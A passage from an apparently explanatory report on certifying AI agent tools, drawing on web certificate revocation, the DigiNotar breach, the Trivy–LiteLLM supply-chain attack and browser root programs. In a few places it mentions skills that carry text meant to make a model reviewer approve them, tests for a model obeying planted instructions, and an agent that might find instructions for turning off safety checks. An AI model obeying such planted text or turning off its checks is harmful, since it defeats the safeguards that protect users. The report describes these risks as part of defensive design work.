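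A provider can offer a dated version and promise not to change it. This gives the certifier a specific version to name in the scope, but customers have to trust the provider to keep the promise. The promise should also cover the filter and the hidden instructions, since changing either can alter the results of a safety test. When the provider retires the dated version, the certifier has to test its replacement as a new model.

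Hardware attestation could eventually replace part of that trust, if providers ran their models on processors that can sign a measurement of the weights and the surrounding software. Siddique lists support for such AI processors among the plans for cMCP. However, every routine fix to the surrounding software would change the measurement, so the certifier would have to approve each fix or measure only the weights and leave the software unchecked.

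Until then, a certifier depends on repeating its tests through an ordinary customer account, which could also expose a switch like Llama 4's. Suppose the approved model obeyed a planted instruction in 1% of tests. The certifier would expect about nine failures in 900 new tests and could raise an alarm at 16 or more. An unchanged model would set off a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the true failure rate had risen to 3%, the alarm would almost certainly sound. If it had risen by half, to 1.5%, the certifier would miss the change more than 70% of the time.

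More tests would detect smaller changes. The certifier should also include new examples, in case the provider has trained the model on the old ones. Even when the tests clearly detect a change, they show only that the service behaves differently. The certifier needs the provider's help to find out whether the cause is the model, the filter or the hidden instructions.

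## Withdrawing a certificate

When a certifier learns that a tool it approved has turned harmful, it has to cancel the approval and tell everyone who relies on it. The web has struggled with the second task since the 1990s. A CA can *revoke* a website's certificate, or withdraw it before it expires. The most serious reason to do so is the theft of the site's private key, which lets the thief pose as the site. Revocation protects visitors only if the notice reaches their browsers.

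### Lists, queries and pushed updates

The oldest method is a *certificate revocation list* (CRL), a signed file in which a CA lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the file from an address in the site's certificate and looks for that certificate's number. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the list for the median certificate was 51 KB, and one of Apple's lists was 76 MB. Most lists expired within a day, so browsers could not save much time by keeping copies.

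With the *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP), the browser instead queries the CA about a single certificate. The CA returns a short signed answer, "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which the browser can reuse for a few days. But each query also reveals to the CA which site someone is visiting, and the browser has to wait for the reply. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts the median delay in Firefox at 100 milliseconds. A website can avoid both problems by fetching the signed answer itself and sending it with its certificate, which is called *stapling*. In March 2015, only about 3% of certificates were hosted only on servers that stapled.

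In the third method, the browser's maker collects revocations and sends them to every browser in advance. Google engineer Adam Langley announced such a list for Chrome in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). To keep the list small, Google wanted to leave out routine revocations, such as those for certificates that a site had replaced. The list held 0.35% of all revocations in 2015 and about 1% (35,000 out of 4 million) by 2025.

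Mozilla's newer system, CRLite, covers every revoked certificate that appears in the public transparency logs. Its first filter matches all the revoked certificates but also flags some good ones by mistake. Since the logs contain the good certificates too, Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and correct them with a second filter. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and downloads an average of 300 kB a day, compared with 300 MB for a full set of CRLs.

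Mozilla includes every revocation because nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. Certificate authorities give no reason for about half of them, and use the available reasons inconsistently for the rest.

### When no answer arrives

A browser that sends an OCSP query may get no reply. It can then refuse the certificate, which engineers call *hard-fail*, or accept it, which they call *soft-fail*. Most browsers chose soft-fail, and a thief with a stolen key can exploit this as follows:

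1. The thief sets up a fake WiFi network in a café, and a customer joins it.
2. The customer tries to visit a bank, and the thief's computer responds with the bank's revoked certificate and proves that it holds the key.
3. The browser asks the CA about the certificate. The thief controls the network and discards the query.
4. The browser gets no answer and accepts the certificate.

The thief has to control the customer's connection to pose as the bank, and can usually use that control to block the query too. Langley criticized soft-fail because it stops protecting the customer during an attack.

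ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explains that attackers who control only the traffic to a website can staple an old "good" answer that hasn't expired yet. They can also use that control to get new certificates from other CAs, which the owner then has to discover and have revoked one by one.

Hard-fail would stop the attack in the café, but it would also stop many legitimate connections. Hotel WiFi often blocks all other traffic until the guest logs in on a secure page, so the browser could not check that page's certificate. An attacker could also make thousands of websites unreachable by overloading one CA's OCSP server. Liu and colleagues still favoured hard-fail, arguing that CAs could spread their answers over many servers and that customers would pressure CAs with unreliable service. This is a reasonable reply to the overload problem, but it doesn't solve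 the problem with hotel login pages.

A pushed list is harder to block, because the thief would have to stop updates from reaching the customer's browser from the revocation until the attack, rather than only for the few seconds the attack takes.

### How often revocation worked

Liu and colleagues found about 5 million valid website certificates in 74 scans of the internet from October 2013 to March 2015. Certificate authorities had revoked more than 8% of those that had not yet expired. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that could expose private keys. But an earlier study they cite found that, a month after Heartbleed became public, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so.

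The researchers then ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. With default settings, no browser both checked every certificate in the chain for revocation and refused to connect when it couldn't get an answer. Internet Explorer did the most checks. No mobile browser checked for revocation, although two on Android requested stapled answers and then accepted the certificate even if the answer was "revoked". The mobile result is now out of date for at least one browser, since Mozilla has extended CRLite to Firefox for Android.

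Records of revocations also tend to disappear. Korzhitskii and Carlsson, in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*, followed 49 million certificates that expired in March 2020, of which CAs had revoked 2.18%. CAs have to keep a certificate's status only until it expires, and Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, dropped its records within three days of expiry. Other CAs changed 589 certificates from "revoked" back to "good". Anyone later investigating a CA's conduct would have had trouble finding out which certificates it had revoked.

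### Let's Encrypt and the three million certificates

A web domain's owner can publish a CAA record listing the certificate authorities (CAs) that may issue certificates for the domain. In February 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that it had not been checking these records properly. If a request covered ten domains that needed a fresh check, its software checked one of them ten times, according to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020). Staff stopped issuing certificates two minutes after confirming the bug and fixed it about two hours later. By then it had affected roughly 3 million, or 2.6%, of Let's Encrypt's active certificates.

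Industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke all the certificates affected by the bug within five days. Its head, Josh Aas, asked for an exemption, writing as jaas in *Let's Encrypt*, a thread on Mozilla's public bug tracker. He argued that exploiting the bug would have required an unlikely series of events. Mozilla replied that it doesn't grant exemptions. A certificate authority has to decide for itself whether revocation would do more harm than breaking the rule, and then explain its decision in public.

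By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%, and left 1,336,893 in place, most of which websites were still using. Let's Encrypt expected visitors who ran into errors to search for a way around them. At the time, the top Google result for Firefox's error message explained how to turn off OCSP checks, and few people would have turned them on again.

The decision seems right for this bug. When staff found the problem, only 445 of the certificates, about 1 in 6,850, belonged to domains whose records prohibited Let's Encrypt from issuing them, and Let's Encrypt revoked those first. But jaas's thread acknowledges that the same reasoning would apply whenever a CA had to revoke millions of certificates at once. If thieves had stolen the keys to 3 million sites, replacing the certificates in five days would have been just as difficult, and leaving them in place would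 have been far more dangerous. Let's Encrypt therefore planned a way to warn websites' software of a coming revocation, so that the software could replace the certificate automatically.

The last of the affected certificates had expired by 29 May 2020, because Let's Encrypt's certificates last only 90 days. If they had lasted 398 days, some could have remained valid until April 2021.

### Shorter lifetimes

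CAs and browser makers have since agreed to rely more on expiry. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where they set common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. According to the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 CAs voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five CAs abstained. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* gives the dates for each step in the reduction.

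If a thief steals a key at a random moment in a certificate's life of *L* days, the time left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *L* days. On average, the thief can use the key for *L*/2 days.

| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Average exposure after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
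| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| Let's Encrypt's short-lived option | 6 days | 3 days |

These averages apply when the victim's browser never learns of a revocation and the site creates a new key each time it renews. If the site keeps the old key, the thief can use it with the new certificate too.

Expiry is more dependable than revocation because the expiry date is in the certificate, so the browser can check it without contacting anyone. A thief who controls the café's network can't change the date. McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that any Let's Encrypt customer could now choose certificates that last 160 hours. ISRG, the non-profit organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, says in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that these certificates don't include an address for checking revocation.

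Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its busiest that year, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt didn't keep records of who visited which site, but a government could have forced it to. Running the service also took resources every year. Let's Encrypt still publishes CRLs, which browser makers can turn into lists that they push to browsers.

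Short lifetimes make websites more dependent on their CA. A site with six-day certificates has to renew more than 50 times a year, and if it always renews two days before expiry, it will go down when its CA is offline for more than two days. Let's Encrypt will reduce its usual lifetime from 90 days to at most 45 by February 2028, but has no plans to make six days the default, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

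### Removing a listing and stopping a tool

A marketplace that removes a malicious tool protects people who haven't installed it yet. If npm had removed postmark-mcp, the email server that secretly copied every message to its developer, offices that already had it would have kept leaking email until someone uninstalled it.

When the official MCP registry removes a server, it usually changes the server's status to "deleted" and keeps the entry available to other software, according to MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy*. In extreme cases, such as when an entry contains illegal text, it may overwrite the entry. Many users find servers through other directories that copy the registry. MCP Registry's *Registry Aggregators* recommends that these directories keep each server's status up to date, but they can choose whether to drop deleted servers. The registry doesn't host the programs themselves,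 so changing a server's status doesn't affect the program or the copies on users' computers.

Keeping the entries improves on the web's practice, because someone can still look up a server that the registry removed a year ago. The label "deleted" is ambiguous, though. It usually means spam, malware or something illegal, but publishers can also set it themselves, for instance when they retire a product. According to a copy of the registry's code on GitCode, they can add an explanation of up to 500 characters, but it is optional. The registry would do better to require an explanation, since CAs' revocation reasons became almost useless partly because so many CAs left them out.

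A server without the "deleted" label isn't necessarily safe. The registry doesn't remove servers for having security flaws, and leaves those decisions to the directories that build on it.

Who can stop an installed copy depends largely on where the tool runs and who controls its updates:

| Tool | Who could stop it after installation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in a user's own folder | The user, or an agent that checks a list before loading it | The skill is an ordinary folder that works without the marketplace |
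| Claude Code plugin with automatic updates | The marketplace, by releasing a harmless version | Pinned copies don't update |
| Remote MCP server | Its operator, or the user's agent by disconnecting | The operator may be the attacker |
| Skill run through Anthropic's API | Anthropic, which runs the container | Copies elsewhere keep working |
| Chrome extension | Google, in every copy of Chrome | None comparable |

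A withdrawal is hardest to enforce for skills in users' own folders. ClawHub can block new downloads, but an agent that already has the skill can keep following it unless its software checks again before loading it. Pinning a tool to one version also blocks a harmless replacement, so a company that pins its tools should have its agents check for withdrawals separately from updates.

Agents that delegate work create another problem. Suppose Marlow's invoice agent lets a second agent read its invoice folder, and the second agent passes that permission to a third. If Marlow withdraws the first agent's access, the other two may keep theirs. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of *cascading revocation* among the weaknesses of today's agent systems. Before working together, agents in its proposed design would check that the signed credentials for each other's skills and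 tools were recent. The researchers have not yet published performance tests or experience from real use.

Certifiers could also give their approvals short lifetimes, but the calculation for stolen keys doesn't directly apply. A thief who has only a website's key can't renew its certificate, because the CA checks again who controls the domain. If a certifier renews a tool's approval every week without examining the tool again, it will also renew approvals for malicious tools. In the 17 months before anyone reported ShadyPanda's extensions, weekly approvals would have helped only if one of the roughly 70 renewals had included a check that caught the malicious code. A short lifetime can still limit how long a tool keeps working after the certifier discovers the problem, even if the user's software never receives a withdrawal notice.

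### An agent that gets no answer

When an agent can't find out whether a tool's certificate has been withdrawn, it has the same two options as a browser: refuse the tool (hard-fail) or use it anyway (soft-fail). If the agent's software can limit what a tool does, the agent can also use the tool with restrictions.

| With no answer, the agent | Cost | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops using the tool | Work halts whenever the status service is down | Anyone who can overload the service |
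| Continues as usual | A withdrawn tool keeps all its access | Anyone who can block the query |
| Continues with fewer permissions | Some tasks fail | The publisher of a tool that can do harm with what remains |

Continuing when a revocation check gets no answer is less risky for tools than it was for websites. Langley points out on ImperialViolet that someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually doesn't control the victim's network, so a soft-fail check of the program's signature will often get through. A stranger who publishes a skill usually doesn't control the network either. But a skill already running with full access to the computer may be able to block later checks, so the agent's software should check before loading a skill, and from somewhere the skill can't reach.

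Stopping can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through paying 40 invoices may leave some paid but not recorded, then pay them again when it restarts. If a check on the tool's certificate gets no answer, it is usually better for the agent to finish recording the current payment before stopping. If the answer is that the tool is malicious, the agent should stop at once.

With fewer permissions, Ledger Tidy could keep adding up invoices but couldn't contact any outside address. It would have to use old tax rates, but it couldn't send the invoices to a thief. It could still delete an invoice by mistake or enter a false total.

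Agents that save recent answers have to stop much less often when the status service is down. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and without saved answers every agent that depends on it would stop for those hours. If each answer is valid for 24 hours and agents ask for a new one every hour, an outage of less than 23 hours stops no agents, and an attacker who blocks the queries can delay the effect of a withdrawal by at most a day. This is probably a good default for tools that can send money or private files. If a tool only formats text in a closed container, agents can keep using it even without a valid answer.

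### The dangers of a remote off-switch

A certifier that can disable a tool on every computer could disable a harmless one everywhere by mistake. In Guo, Jia and colleagues' test, VirusTotal flagged 0.1% of harmless skills, and Sentry's language-model scanner flagged 23.4%. At those rates, a marketplace with 67,000 skills that automatically disabled everything flagged would switch off about 67 harmless skills with VirusTotal and more than 15,000 with Sentry's scanner. A scan result may be enough to pause new downloads, but a person should confirm it before the marketplace disables a tool that people are already using.

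Someone could also misuse the switch on purpose. Someone who stole the certifier's key could turn off a company's security plugin just before breaking in. A marketplace could disable a competitor's tool, or a government could order the marketplace to disable one that helps people get around censorship. Unlike removing a listing, using the switch would also take the tool away from people who already have it.

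Some of these risks depend on how the switch works. A command that can only stop a tool is safer than an update channel, through which a thief could install something new. A public log of every withdrawal, with the reason, would make abuse easier to detect. The owner of a computer should also be able to overrule the certifier, although this raises Let's Encrypt's worry again, that people will look up how to turn off the checks. An agent trying to finish a task might find the same instructions, so only a person should be able to turn them off.

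Requiring approval from two organisations would protect against a single stolen key, but it would slow down an urgent withdrawal. As a compromise, the certifier could disable a tool on its own for 24 hours, but would need a second organisation's signature to keep it disabled. The certifier must not be able to renew the 24 hours by itself, because it could then keep the tool disabled indefinitely without the second signature.

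## When the certifier is broken into

A certifier can only revoke an approval it knows about. If an intruder issues approvals in the certifier's name and tampers with its records, there may be no complete list of what to revoke. This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA). It sold certificates for websites and for legally binding electronic signatures, and Dutch government services such as vehicle registration depended on it.

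### The DigiNotar breach

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the breach for the Dutch interior ministry. The security company Fox-IT, where they worked, copied the disks of 265 systems.

The intruder got into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 through two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. By 1 July the intruder had reached the protected part of the network, which held the certificate authority (CA) servers. The intruder issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July and had issued 283 by midnight. Two later batches of 124 each brought the known total to 531, for sites including Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA.

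DigiNotar had an automatic check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the check had stopped working. It ran again on 19 July and revealed a mismatch. Staff revoked 128 fraudulent certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). By the end of July DigiNotar thought it had contained the breach. It did not warn the public or the browser makers, although on 28 July it found that someone in Iran had checked the status of a fraudulent certificate.

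On 4 August someone began using a certificate for Google's sites that DigiNotar had missed. The attacker redirected people trying to reach Google to a fake site, and their browsers accepted the certificate because they trusted DigiNotar. The attacker could probably read the victims' Gmail and use it to reset their passwords for other services.

Many of the browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid. Its server returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. Hoogstraaten and colleagues place 95% of those addresses in Iran, and most of the others they sampled belonged to services that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share an address and some older browsers never made the check.

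The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser on a Google support forum. Chrome applied an extra check to certificates for Google's own sites, and the certificate the user received failed it. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening, after the Dutch government's computer emergency team contacted the company.

DigiNotar kept the breach quiet for 40 days, and the large-scale attack began on the 16th day. Mozilla decided to remove DigiNotar from Firefox on the day it heard about the fraudulent certificate and released the update a day later (Nightingale, 2011, *Fraudulent *.google.com Certificate*). Mozilla might have acted less drastically in July, before anyone had seen an attack. But if DigiNotar had told the browser makers on 19 July, they would have had two weeks to protect most of the victims.

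### Why revocation could not repair the damage

A CA revokes a certificate by its serial number. DigiNotar's logs recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number, and the intruder had deleted records from the databases that held both. The investigators never found the serial numbers of 198 of the 531 known fraudulent certificates.

They also found 236 serial numbers that didn't match any certificate. Of these, 203 were on the server that had issued the 198 untraceable certificates, so most of the 203 probably belonged to those certificates. The other 33 were on three servers whose logs showed no fraudulent certificates. Software errors may explain them, but they could also belong to certificates that nobody has ever seen.

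The logs couldn't settle this because DigiNotar kept them on the CA servers, where the intruder had full control. Logging stopped on one server for about eight hours on 2 July, and on another for six and a half hours after the intruder's first night of issuing fraudulent certificates. Suspicious entries were still evidence of misuse, but finding none didn't rule it out. VASCO, DigiNotar's parent company, said an outside audit in July had concluded that DigiNotar had revoked every fraudulent certificate.

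On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its server on 1 September to return "revoked" for any serial number missing from its office records. Until then the server had returned "good" for any certificate DigiNotar hadn't revoked, as the technical standard prescribed. The change covered certificates that nobody could list, but an attacker who controlled a victim's connection could still block the query. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the intruder had copied genuine certificates, keeping the serial numbers and dates but changing the key. The server would have returned "good" for those copies too.

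The intruder could sign certificates without stealing DigiNotar's private keys. DigiNotar kept the keys in a separate hardware device that signed whatever the CA servers sent, as long as someone had activated the key with a smartcard. Many keys were always active so that the servers could publish revocation lists automatically. DigiNotar also required two people to approve each request, but staff applied that rule in an earlier step, which the intruder bypassed by going straight to the CA servers.

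Only one of DigiNotar's CAs escaped suspicion. It issued certificates for card payments in shops, and its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout the breach. The intruder had also taken over that CA's server, but could not have used it to sign anything without the card.

The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Organisations of notaries and bailiffs had done nothing wrong, but they had no second supplier ready. They went to court to keep their signature certificates until they had replacements, and lost.

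### What the auditors had certified

On 1 November 2010, less than eight months before the break-in, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates met two European standards. The certificate was valid for three years, with yearly checks.

The intruder reached DigiNotar's CA servers over the network, bypassing the hand scanner, PIN lock and double doors that protected their room. Prins found that a single login with a weak password gave access to all the CA servers. The servers his team examined had no antivirus software, and DigiNotar had no secure central log.

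DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee later used the audits in its defence, arguing that they had never criticised the shared login system or the missing central log. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, rejected this argument in its *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012), replying that a security measure isn't adequate just because an auditor didn't object to it. OPTA added that it would have judged the lack of antivirus software and central logging a violation even without a break-in.

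OPTA was right about the audits, but its answer doesn't explain why nobody had acted earlier. Dutch law presumed that a company with a valid audit certificate met the legal requirements. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a study of how the Dutch government handled the breach, notes in its summary that the criteria for supervision were unclear.

The same audit firm had been more cautious in a longer report on DigiNotar, in which de Bruijn (2008) warned that errors or fraud might go undetected and that later changes could make the conclusions invalid. The 2010 certificate has no such warning. After the breach, participants on a Mozilla mailing list discussed whether Mozilla should still accept the audit firm's reports. In the same thread, Wilson (2011) confirmed that the certificate also covered DigiNotar's extended validation certificates.

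### Why Comodo survived

Comodo, a much larger CA, had been breached in March 2011. The attacker obtained the login of a partner firm that checked applicants on Comodo's behalf, and used it to order nine certificates for seven web domains, including Google, Yahoo and Skype sites. Comodo said its own signing systems were not breached. A script at DigiNotar contained the same Persian phrase that had appeared after the Comodo attack, so the same person may have been responsible for both.

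Some commenters on Nightingale's post wrote that Comodo had noticed the breach within hours, revoked the certificates immediately and told the browser makers. Others thought Mozilla should have removed Comodo too, and one suspected that browser makers treated DigiNotar more harshly because it was too small to sue them.

Size may have played a part, but Comodo could also list the fraudulent certificates, because the partner's login could only order them through Comodo's normal system, which recorded each one. Browser makers could therefore block those nine and leave the rest alone. At DigiNotar, the intruder controlled both the system that signed certificates and the system that recorded them. Mozilla said it removed the whole CA because the extent of the fraud was unclear.

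### A security scanner as the way in

In March 2026, attackers used the security scanner Trivy to reach LiteLLM, one of the most widely used packages in AI software. Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call many companies' language models in the same way. Its developers ran Trivy on their code as part of the automated process that built new versions.

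| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploit a mistake in Trivy's GitHub settings and take an access token |
| 1 March | Trivy's team discloses the breach and replaces its passwords and keys, but misses some |
| 19 March, 17:43 | The attackers begin replacing released versions of Trivy's tools with malicious ones |
| 19 March, 20:38 | Trivy's team discovers the attack and starts removing the malicious files |
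| 22 March | The attackers get back in and publish two more malicious versions |
| 24 March, 10:39 | A malicious version of LiteLLM appears on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, soon followed by another |
| 1 hour 19 minutes after upload | PyPI receives the first report from a user |
| 2 hours 32 minutes after upload | PyPI blocks downloads |

The Trivy dates come from Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), and the last two times from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

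The altered Trivy collected passwords and keys from the machine it ran on, then did its normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside altered versions. Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have locked those versions after changing them. If so, the badge was accurate, but the versions it marked as unchangeable already contained the malware.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how the attack spread to LiteLLM, which they run. LiteLLM's build process always used the newest version of Trivy. Trivy ran in the same environment as the publishing step, and that environment held long-lasting passwords for PyPI and other sites. Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's code, but not the password for publishing new versions. The attackers apparently took that password and uploaded their own versions directly to PyPI.

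LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure of over two and a half hours is more plausible. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 installations of all versions, fewer than the malicious downloads alone. PyPI's longer period would account for about 258,000. The malicious downloads would be 46% of that total, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

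The attack could have lasted longer. Trend Micro (2026) reports that people noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their machines. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch. In August, the security company Corgea (2026) described reports that the malware may have reached roughly 434,000 automated build processes in more than 2,500 organisations, though these are not confirmed thefts.

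Users who had pinned LiteLLM to an older version were safe, as were those who used its official container image, which also pinned its components. PyPI recommends waiting for a period, such as three days, before installing any new version, except for urgent security fixes. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM. Waiting works only if somebody else installs the new version first and notices a problem, and it wouldn't have helped against the browser extensions that stayed malicious for 17 months.

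Aqua Security found no sign that the attackers had reached the version of Trivy in its commercial product. The company builds that version on separate systems with separate passwords and reviews changes to the free version before adopting them. LiteLLM has since decided to run its security scans and publishing in isolated environments and to replace long-lasting publishing passwords with ones that expire quickly.

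### What a certifier needs before a breach

A certifier of agent tools is more exposed than LiteLLM was, because it deliberately collects malicious files and opens them. Its scanners may have flaws that a submitted file can exploit. If a language model does the review, a skill may also contain text written to make the model approve it. The certifier should therefore assume that an attacker will eventually control the review system, and make sure that controlling that system isn't enough to sign anything.

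**The signing key should be kept away from the review system.** The review machines should hold no passwords for signing or publishing. They can send a separate signing machine a short request containing the package's hash, the scope and the verdict. For tools with access to money or private files, the signing device itself should require a second approval from a person with their own key. DigiNotar had a two-person rule, but its signing device didn't enforce it.

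An intruder in the review system could still send false verdicts for low-risk tools, and the signing machine would sign them. The certifier also needs a way to find these verdicts afterwards.

**The certifier should keep its record of approvals with another organisation.** The signing machine should send the details of each approval to that organisation's transparency log, and sign only after it gets a receipt. The signing device can also keep a count that no other machine can reset. If it has signed 10,531 approvals and the log holds 10,000, the certifier knows that 531 are missing, even if it can't tell what they were. Fox-IT's investigators had no such count, so they couldn't say whether the 531 fraudulent certificates they had found were all of them.

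Someone has to compare the log with the reviewers' own notes every day, and an alarm should go off if the comparison doesn't run. DigiNotar had the right check, but it was broken, and nobody fixed it for at least nine days when it was needed.

**Certifiers should limit what one key can approve.** Suppose a certifier approves 500 tools a day and has used the same key for three years. If a thief copies the key and the certifier can't tell which approvals are genuine, about 547,500 are in doubt. If the certifier changes its key every month, destroys the old one and uses separate keys for ten kinds of tool, a stolen key puts at most about 1,500 in doubt. At 38 minutes each, the rate from Liu, Wang and colleagues' hand labelling, six people could review those 1,500 approvals again in a month, but would need about 30 years to review all 547,500.

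Separate keys help only if an intruder can't get them all at once. DigiNotar had dozens of certificate authorities on eight servers, but one password opened every server. Users' software also has to check what each key is allowed to approve, or a thief could use a key meant for text formatters to approve a payment tool.

**A certifier should replace every credential at once.** Trivy's team disclosed its first breach and replaced its passwords and keys. But SecurityWeek quotes the maintainers as saying that the replacement "was not atomic", meaning that some old credentials still worked while the new ones were in use. An intruder who still has access can use it to steal the new credentials. A certifier should keep a list of every credential it would have to cancel, and practise cancelling all of them together. Cancelling them together will interrupt its service, which is easier to accept if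 it has planned for it.

The certifier's contracts with marketplaces and agent makers should require it to report a break-in within 24 hours of confirming that an intruder reached its review or signing systems, even if it has found no false approvals. The DigiNotar case shows why the certifier can't wait for a full investigation. An outside firm gave DigiNotar a report in eight days but missed the certificate that did the most harm.

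A certifier has reasons to wait before reporting a breach, since an early report may be a false alarm or may prompt the intruder to destroy evidence. It can reduce the second risk by first telling marketplaces privately, so that they can stop accepting new approvals, and telling the public soon afterwards. A harder problem is that a certifier may lose its business if it is honest. One commenter on Nightingale's post predicted that after DigiNotar's removal, the next certificate authority would "try to cover their fault better". A duty to disclose will therefore work better if marketplaces are more lenient with a certifier that reports promptly and can list its false approvals than with one that hides a breach.

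### What a relying party should do in the first day

Suppose ExampleScan, the fictional scanner that approved Ledger Tidy, announces on 10 December that an intruder has been in its systems since at least 1 December. A company that relies on ExampleScan's approvals doesn't yet know which are false. It also has to check whether it ever ran ExampleScan's software on its own machines, because the software could have exposed its passwords, as Trivy did.

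In the first hour, the company should limit the damage:

1. **Stop accepting new approvals.** Turn off automatic installation and updates for any tool that depends on ExampleScan's verdict. Leave other security updates on.
2. **Disconnect the riskiest tools.** Start with recently installed or updated tools that can send money, read private files or use passwords. Unless a tool looks malicious, let it finish recording any payment first.
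3. **Stop running the certifier's software.** This includes scanners that run automatically when developers build a program. They are easy to forget because nobody starts them by hand.

The next few hours are for finding out what the company has:

4. **List the affected tools.** Include those that arrived as part of something else. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks and MCP servers might have installed its package without the user asking for it. Check saved containers and local copies too.
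5. **Sort them by the company's own records.** A thief with a signing key can put any date on an approval. If the company installed Ledger Tidy on 5 November and its saved hash still matches, the later break-in is no reason to suspect it. A tool installed on 3 December is suspect, even if its approval says October.
6. **Add a safety margin.** The first false approval an investigator finds may not be the first one. DigiNotar's intruder was inside for 23 days before creating a certificate, and certifiers often revise such dates. It would be sensible to include tools installed in the month before 1 December.

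Before the day ends, the company should deal with anything that may already have leaked:

7. **Save the evidence, then change the passwords.** If a suspect tool or scanner ran on a machine, disconnect the machine from the network and copy its logs and disk. Then replace every password and key it could reach, working from a different machine, and cancel the old ones at the same time. Waiting for proof of theft gives the thief more time to use them.
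8. **Get a second opinion on essential tools.** Another scanner can check them, or the company can compare the files with the publisher's source code. LiteLLM did this for its older releases and published the hashes of those that matched. A new approval from ExampleScan isn't useful until it has rebuilt its signing system.
9. **Tell the people affected.** If a suspect tool could read customers' invoices, the company may have a legal duty to notify them or a regulator, often with a short deadline.

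Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) listed the affected versions of the Trivy images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software. It also gave the start and end of the affected period to the minute, so users could check their own download records. ExampleScan may not be able to give such precise details, and the company shouldn't wait until it can before warning users.

A household or a five-person firm can't do all of this, but it can remove every tool it has installed or updated since the start of November and change the passwords those tools could reach, beginning with email and banking. It can then reinstall only the tools it needs, after somebody else has checked them.

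Most of these steps depend on records the company made before the breach. It needs a list of its tools that gives each one's hash, installation date and access, stored where the tools can't change it. Without that list, it would have to treat every tool ExampleScan ever approved as suspect.

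## Removing a certifier from trust

Mozilla decided to remove DigiNotar on the day it heard about the false Google certificate. Most certificate authorities (CAs) that lose browsers' trust do so more slowly, after months or years of broken rules, and often without a break-in.

### Who decides, and how

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft run separate root programs and make separate decisions, so a removal by one affects only software that uses its list. But website owners want every visitor to be able to reach their site, so a CA that loses one popular browser will probably lose most of its customers. Chrome has about 65% of browser use, according to Focus Taiwan's *Google Chrome to distrust newer Chunghwa Telecom digital certificates* (2025).

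Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), a certificate authority (CA) stays on Chrome's list only while Google judges, at its own discretion, that the CA's value to users exceeds the risk of trusting it. The CA needs a full audit every year and has to report every breach of the rules, however harmless it seems, on Mozilla's public bug tracker.

The removal of Entrust in 2024 shows the usual procedure:

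1. Entrust issued faulty certificates because it had misunderstood a rule. Mozilla (2024) considered the errors fairly minor at first, but Entrust deliberately kept issuing faulty certificates and was slow to revoke them.
2. Mozilla published a summary of the incidents and gave Entrust until 7 June to explain the causes and propose measurable improvements.
3. Anyone could comment on Entrust's report. One participant listed seven promises that Entrust had made after similar incidents in 2020, and found several of them in the new plan almost unchanged.
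4. Google announced its decision in late June. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla followed on 31 July.
5. Chrome set its cut-off for new Entrust certificates at 11 November, and Firefox at 30 November. Older certificates could stay in use until they expired.

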